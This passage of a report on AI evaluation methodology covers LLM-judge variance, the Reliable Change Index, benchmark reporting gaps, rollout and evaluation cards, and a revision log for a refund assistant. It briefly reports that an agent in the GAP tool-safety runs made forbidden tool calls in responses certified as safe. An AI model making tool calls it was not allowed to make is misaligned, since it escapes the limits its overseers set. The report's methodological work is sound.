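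In this case, a team would gain more from adding judges or items than from improving the prompt. That might not hold elsewhere. A language model wrote most of the prompt wordings, so they may have been more alike than wordings from different people, and the percentages depend on the scale of the analysis. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 80% of the time in the safety task and 49% of the time in a task that rated political ideology. Intervals that included the other sources of uncertainty contained it 93% of the time in both tasks. Averaging several judges does not remove any bias they share.

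A pilot study can be much smaller. Messing estimates that 30 items, two wordings and three repetitions (180 calls in total) are enough to find the largest source of variation. To measure disagreement between judges, a team needs at least two judges to score some of the same items.

### The Reliable Change Index

An unchanged average can also hide changes on individual tasks. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) looked for these changes using the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has changed by more than a test's measurement error. Cacioli treated each benchmark question as a patient and had the old and new versions of a model each answer it ten times.

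The standard error of measurement, SEM, is calculated from the spread of the scores and the reliability r of the test:

SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

The index divides the change in a question's score by the combined error of the two versions:

RCI = (p₂ − p₁) / √(SEM₁² + SEM₂²)

An index above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change. For Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the errors were 0.058 and 0.062, which combine to 0.085. The smallest detectable change is therefore 1.96 × 0.085, or about 0.167. A question that goes from five correct answers in ten to seven has an index of 0.2/0.085 = 2.35 and counts as improved, while one that goes from five to six has an index of 1.18 and doesn't.

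This threshold is too low for such questions. The SEM is an average over all 2,000 questions, including 1,430 that showed no variation because Llama 3 got them either always right or always wrong. Scores vary far more on a question that a model answers correctly half of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.158 over ten answers. Even with no real change between versions, their scores on such a question will differ by two or more answers about half of the time, and the index will classify this as a reliable change.

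Cacioli's results for a move from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 are more convincing because the changes were large. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but by the index, 306 questions improved and 254 got worse. The median change among these questions was nine answers in ten, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Qwen 3 was better at economics, physics and psychology but worse at law, so a legal team that upgraded because of the higher average could have ended up with a worse model for its work.

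The same calculation works for a whole score if the team has run an unchanged agent several times. The scaffold that Lehmann and Vahdati ran ten times had a standard deviation of 3.99 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 3.99, or 5.6 points. If two versions each varied as much as that scaffold, their scores would have to differ by about 11 points for the change to count as reliable. Averaging three runs of each version would lower the threshold to about 6.4 points, which is more than twice the average held-out gain from two rounds of revision.

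## How the development of an evaluation is documented and reported

Suppose the shop's builders report that a new version of their assistant passes 86 of 100 tasks. On its own, that result has a 95% interval of about 78% to 91%. But the builders may have tried eight prompts and reported only the best. If every prompt had a true pass rate of 80% and the scores varied independently, the best score would average between 85% and 86%. In practice the inflation would be smaller, because every prompt is tested on the same tasks and the scores would tend to rise and fall together. A reader who doesn't know how many prompts were tried can't estimate the inflation.

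The builders may also have compared three judges, reworded the rubric and dropped some tasks, and it matters whether they did so before or after seeing results. Dropping five tasks before any run because the refund tool can't complete them makes the score more accurate. But if the builders look for faults only among the tasks that the new version failed, dropping the faulty ones biases the score upwards, even when every fault is real. Readers can't tell from the final list of tasks which of these happened.

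### How much evaluations report

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They checked whether each result came with the basic settings needed to reproduce it, such as the prompt template and the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported a result, the outside reports included 16.6% of the settings and the developers' reports included none. These figures may somewhat overstate how many settings go unreported, since the software reads public databases and could miss a setting in a paper's appendix.

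Failed runs are also hard to find. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) audited 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating agents. None showed the number of failed or skipped runs beside the score. Most dropped such runs without a visible count, and some included them in the score.

The rule that turns runs into a score can matter just as much. Masters and colleagues re-graded saved outputs from MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning engineering tasks, and found a pass rate of 34.2% under one definition of success and 13.3% under another.

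Benchmark builders often say little about their own tests' flaws. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues audited, eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design or code, and none met all of the checklist's reporting items. According to Kili Technology, which sells a platform for running benchmarks, a 2025 review of 445 benchmarks also found widespread gaps in construct validity, meaning it is doubtful whether many of them measure the ability they are supposed to.

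None of these figures measures how often teams publish the history of an evaluation. Reuel and colleagues deliberately leave most of that history out of their cards, including pilot runs, commitments made before a run and changes made during one. Evaluators rarely publish these details, and a form that required them might go unused. The cards instead link to preregistrations, plans that researchers record before they collect data.

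### What each proposal would expose

Some errors would be obvious from one extra number. Liu proposes four disclosures for agent leaderboards and a way to circulate corrections, all prompted by the errors in the two leaderboards:

| What the leaderboard would publish | What readers would have noticed |
|---|---|
| The share of runs that the harness graded | "Graded 51%" beside the Generalist's accuracy of 0.30 |
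| Cost from top-level call records only, and the ratio of all recorded usage to top-level usage | A ratio of exactly 2 where the harness had counted calls twice |
| Who produced each logged action: the agent, the simulated customer or the grader | The grader's actions in the agent's record |
| The exact version of the grader and task data, and every verdict that a re-grade changed | Hundreds of passes turning into failures when the simulated phone's tools were missing |
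| A list of known errors inside the downloadable archive | The corrections that now appear only on the website |

Naming the exact version is called pinning. The τ²-bench maintainers already do part of this. They published scores from before and after the banking re-grade, and since version 2.0.0 they have kept old and new results on separate tabs with a warning not to compare them.

These checks each need only a few lines of code, but they are tailored to errors Liu had already found. They would not expose a judge that passes bad replies, for example. The list of known errors also would not reach anyone who downloaded the archive before the maintainers added it.

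The reporting part of the Agentic Benchmark Checklist is broader, with 13 items. Zhu and colleagues want builders to release their data and code, keep test items out of training data, state which ability they are measuring, estimate the effect of known flaws, and report statistical significance and baselines. For example, including the do-nothing agent among τ-bench's baselines would have shown readers how many tasks it passes.

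The checklist also calls for evidence of a judge's accuracy. WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, used a judge without this evidence, and the judge accepted empty replies when the correct answer was "N/A".

Once a team has measured its judge's error rates, it can publish a corrected pass rate, with an interval, alongside the raw one. It should also report the number of human labels and the version they came from, because readers need both to assess the correction. If the team reports the best of eight prompts on the same tasks it used to choose that prompt, the corrected score will still tend to be too high, because the correction doesn't account for selection.

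The most detailed advice on recording revisions comes from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. For each change to an evaluation, the network recommends recording what changed, why, and how it affected the results. It also advises evaluators to list the settings they tried and discarded, and to tag every log as a debugging, development or final run. A reader of these records would know, for example, that the evaluators had tried eight prompts.

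The network also recommends defining the ability precisely, stating what the test leaves out, and explaining the choice of tasks and metrics. For the shop, "handles refunds well" could mean that the right customer got the right amount or that the customer was satisfied. If the rubric mostly scores politeness, choosing one of these definitions would show that the rubric measures something else.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests tuning on 70% to 80% of the items and keeping the other 20% to 30% for one final test, so that selection doesn't inflate the final score. These rules of thumb suit large benchmarks better than small ones. A team with 50 tasks would have at most 15 for the final test, and if 12 of those passed, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate would run from 55% to 93%.

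The advice is for outside evaluators who run existing tests, so it doesn't cover building new ones. It expands on a draft guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened for comment in January 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In August, NIST released another draft with a four-stage method for organisations that build their own evaluations, according to the American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

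Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score should come with the results of any manual review, the unstated details that the tests require, the steps taken against leaks, the remaining uncertainty, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

Ganhotra's main example is SWE-bench. An audit trail would have shown readers that a patch could fail because it lacked a function name the issue never mentioned. OpenAI's two audits supplied much of this information, but only after people had used the scores for months. For SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI published its conclusion but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't use those verdicts to exclude the broken tasks and recalculate a model's score.

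Masters and colleagues propose that researchers publish the runs themselves in a "rollout card", which contains the complete record of each run, the rule that produced the score, and a list of what that rule ignored or excluded. A team that left crashed trials out of its pass rate would have to list them, and others could calculate the rate with the crashes included. Researchers can also use saved runs to answer new questions. For example, in GAP, a published set of tool-safety runs, the agent had made forbidden tool calls in 20.6% of the responses certified as safe.

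A rollout card covers the runs behind a reported score. If a team tries eight prompts, discards seven and reports the score from the eighth, the card gives a complete record of those runs, but readers won't see the runs from the other seven prompts unless the team publishes cards for them too.

### A dated list of changes

*Agreement Without Alignment*, the study that rewrote the rubric clauses that judges disagreed on, has a good example of a revision log in its appendix. The log has nine entries from October 5 to 8, 2026, each with a date and a reason. Eight came before the researchers had scored any evaluation items or extracted the items' human labels.

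The first of the eight made the design workable. The original plan was to rewrite the five most disputed clauses for each quality being rated. A rehearsal showed that in 10 of 11 cases this left too few other clauses for an equal-sized control, so the researchers limited the rewrites to at most half of the clauses. They made this change before committing the plan to version control.

Most of the other changes came after that commitment and involved the judges or the output format. For example, the researchers allowed Claude Opus 5.5 longer outputs after 9 of 90 trial outputs were cut off.

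The ninth entry reports that the program sending requests to the judges stopped during the evaluation for an unknown reason. The researchers restarted it and resent one batch of 100 requests, out of about 130,000 requests in total. The provider's records showed that the first attempt had never arrived, so the researchers could not have kept the better of two results.

The change that most deserves suspicion let Claude Haiku 4.5 join the panel of judges. To join, a judge had to score each clearly good test answer above its bad counterpart. Haiku gave one such pair the same score, and the researchers then relaxed the rule to allow one tie. They acknowledge that they did this after seeing the failure, and report that no other past failure would have passed under the new rule. If the paper had contained only the final rule, readers would not have known that Haiku failed the original one. Because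 the log records the change, they can ask whether the results hold without Haiku.

The log also shows that the researchers replaced a judge, perhaps unnecessarily. They swapped Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for a newer version because its replies had the wrong format. The newer version failed as well, and a test then showed that the setting meant to enforce the format had no effect on requests sent in batches.

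If the dates are right, the researchers can't have chosen the first eight changes for their effect on the final results. Readers have to trust the dates, because the researchers registered the plan themselves rather than with an outside registry. They also printed the start of a hash, a fingerprint calculated from the file that fixed the rubrics, judge settings and sample. This can help show that a file released later is the same one, but not that the file existed before the evaluation. To show that, the researchers would have had to give the full hash to someone outside the team before the first result.

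### A log for the shop's assistant

A product team can fit a log on one page. Before changing anything, the builders of the shop's assistant write down a plan. They will use 100 tasks for development and set aside 60 others. At the end, both versions will attempt the 60 tasks, and people will grade the results without knowing which version produced them. The new version will go live if the 95% interval for the difference rules out a loss of more than five percentage points.

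The log then gets one row for each revision. The last two columns show how many of the 100 development runs pass under the grading in use at that point. Saved outputs are re-graded whenever the grading changes.

| Date | Type of change | Change and reason | Versions tried | Old agent passes | New agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1 | None (start) | | | 64 | |
| September 3 | Code | The harness had counted unreadable judge replies as failures. It now asks the judge again. | 1 | 69 | |
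| September 8 | Agent | A new prompt tells the agent to check the order date before it issues a refund. | 4 | 69 | 73 |
| September 15 | Rubric and labels | Replies must now say when the refund will arrive, because staff had been failing those that didn't. Staff relabelled all 80 calibration items. | 2 | 60 | 66 |
| September 22 | Judge | The provider is withdrawing the old model. The builders chose the replacement by its sensitivity and specificity, without looking at its pass rate. | 3 | 71 | 76 |

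Without the log, the builders could only report that the score rose from 64% to 76%. But the old agent's saved outputs now score 71%, so seven of the twelve points come from changes to the grading and five from the new agent. Of the grading changes, the code added five points, the stricter rubric took away nine and the new judge added eleven. The builders can also use the log to explain why the new agent's score fell from 73% to 66% on September 15, when nobody had changed the agent.

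The five-point gain may be partly luck, since the builders picked the best of four prompts on these same tasks. On the 60 held-out tasks, people pass 39 of the old version's results and 43 of the new version's. The new version passes seven tasks that the old one failed and fails three that the old one passed. The difference is 6.7 points, with an interval of about −4 to 17. Under the plan, the new version can go live because the interval excludes a loss of more than five points. A smaller loss is still possible, so the builders can't yet claim an improvement. They set this rule before seeing the result, so they couldn't choose one to suit it.

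The EvalGen study found that people often discover what they want only after reading some outputs, so the plan leaves the rubric open to revision. It should specify what the builders do when the rubric changes. Here, they relabelled the calibration set and re-graded both agents' outputs. They should settle the rubric before anyone opens the held-out results.

### What documentation costs

Re-grading with the judge usually costs less than the staff time. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, about 130,000 judge requests cost $237, or 18 cents per hundred. At that price, re-grading 100 outputs from each of the two agents would cost less than 40 cents, although long transcripts would cost more. Staff time is needed to relabel 80 items and grade the 120 held-out results.

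Forms also take time to fill in, and Reuel and colleagues argue that earlier ones duplicated work and never became widely used. Software can fill in the dates, version numbers and counts, leaving the builders to write the reason for each change. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open which practices a team with few resources should put first. Saving the outputs and recording the changes are good candidates, because both are hard to reconstruct later.

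Zhu and colleagues want benchmarks to be open but also protected from contamination. These aims conflict, because publishing a full transcript usually reveals the task and sometimes the answer. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard encrypts its archives and publishes a script that decrypts them with a fixed passphrase. This makes the text less likely to end up in training data by accident, while still allowing audits like Liu's. The proposal from Masters and colleagues allows a team to withhold or redact records if it states what is missing and why.

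Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy too. Ganhotra points out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but didn't disclose what the benchmark contained or how anyone had checked it. OpenAI could keep the tasks private and still publish the number of tasks, the type of grader, the grader's measured error rates and any changes made between the two scores. Readers would still have to trust those figures unless an outside auditor had access to the tasks.

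Disclosure can also be selective. The same post noted evidence of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro, and Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.7 had a similar footnote about three versions of SWE-bench. Such a footnote is useful, but a second score that excluded the suspect tasks would show how much those tasks affect the result.

A completed form may also be wrong, as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's cost column was. Publishing the code would not have been enough to reveal the doubled costs because, as Liu notes, anyone who reruns faulty code gets the same faulty result. *Evaluation Cards*, a paper about better reporting, contains smaller errors. It gives the number of results as both 101,843 and 101,955, and the number of interviews as both 10 and 12.

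Someone therefore has to compare the log with the saved records. In the shop, a colleague who didn't write the log could pick ten outputs from each row, grade them again with the versions listed in that row, and compare the new verdicts with the saved ones. A judge may give a different verdict on one or two. If more differ, the builders should find out why before they report the score.
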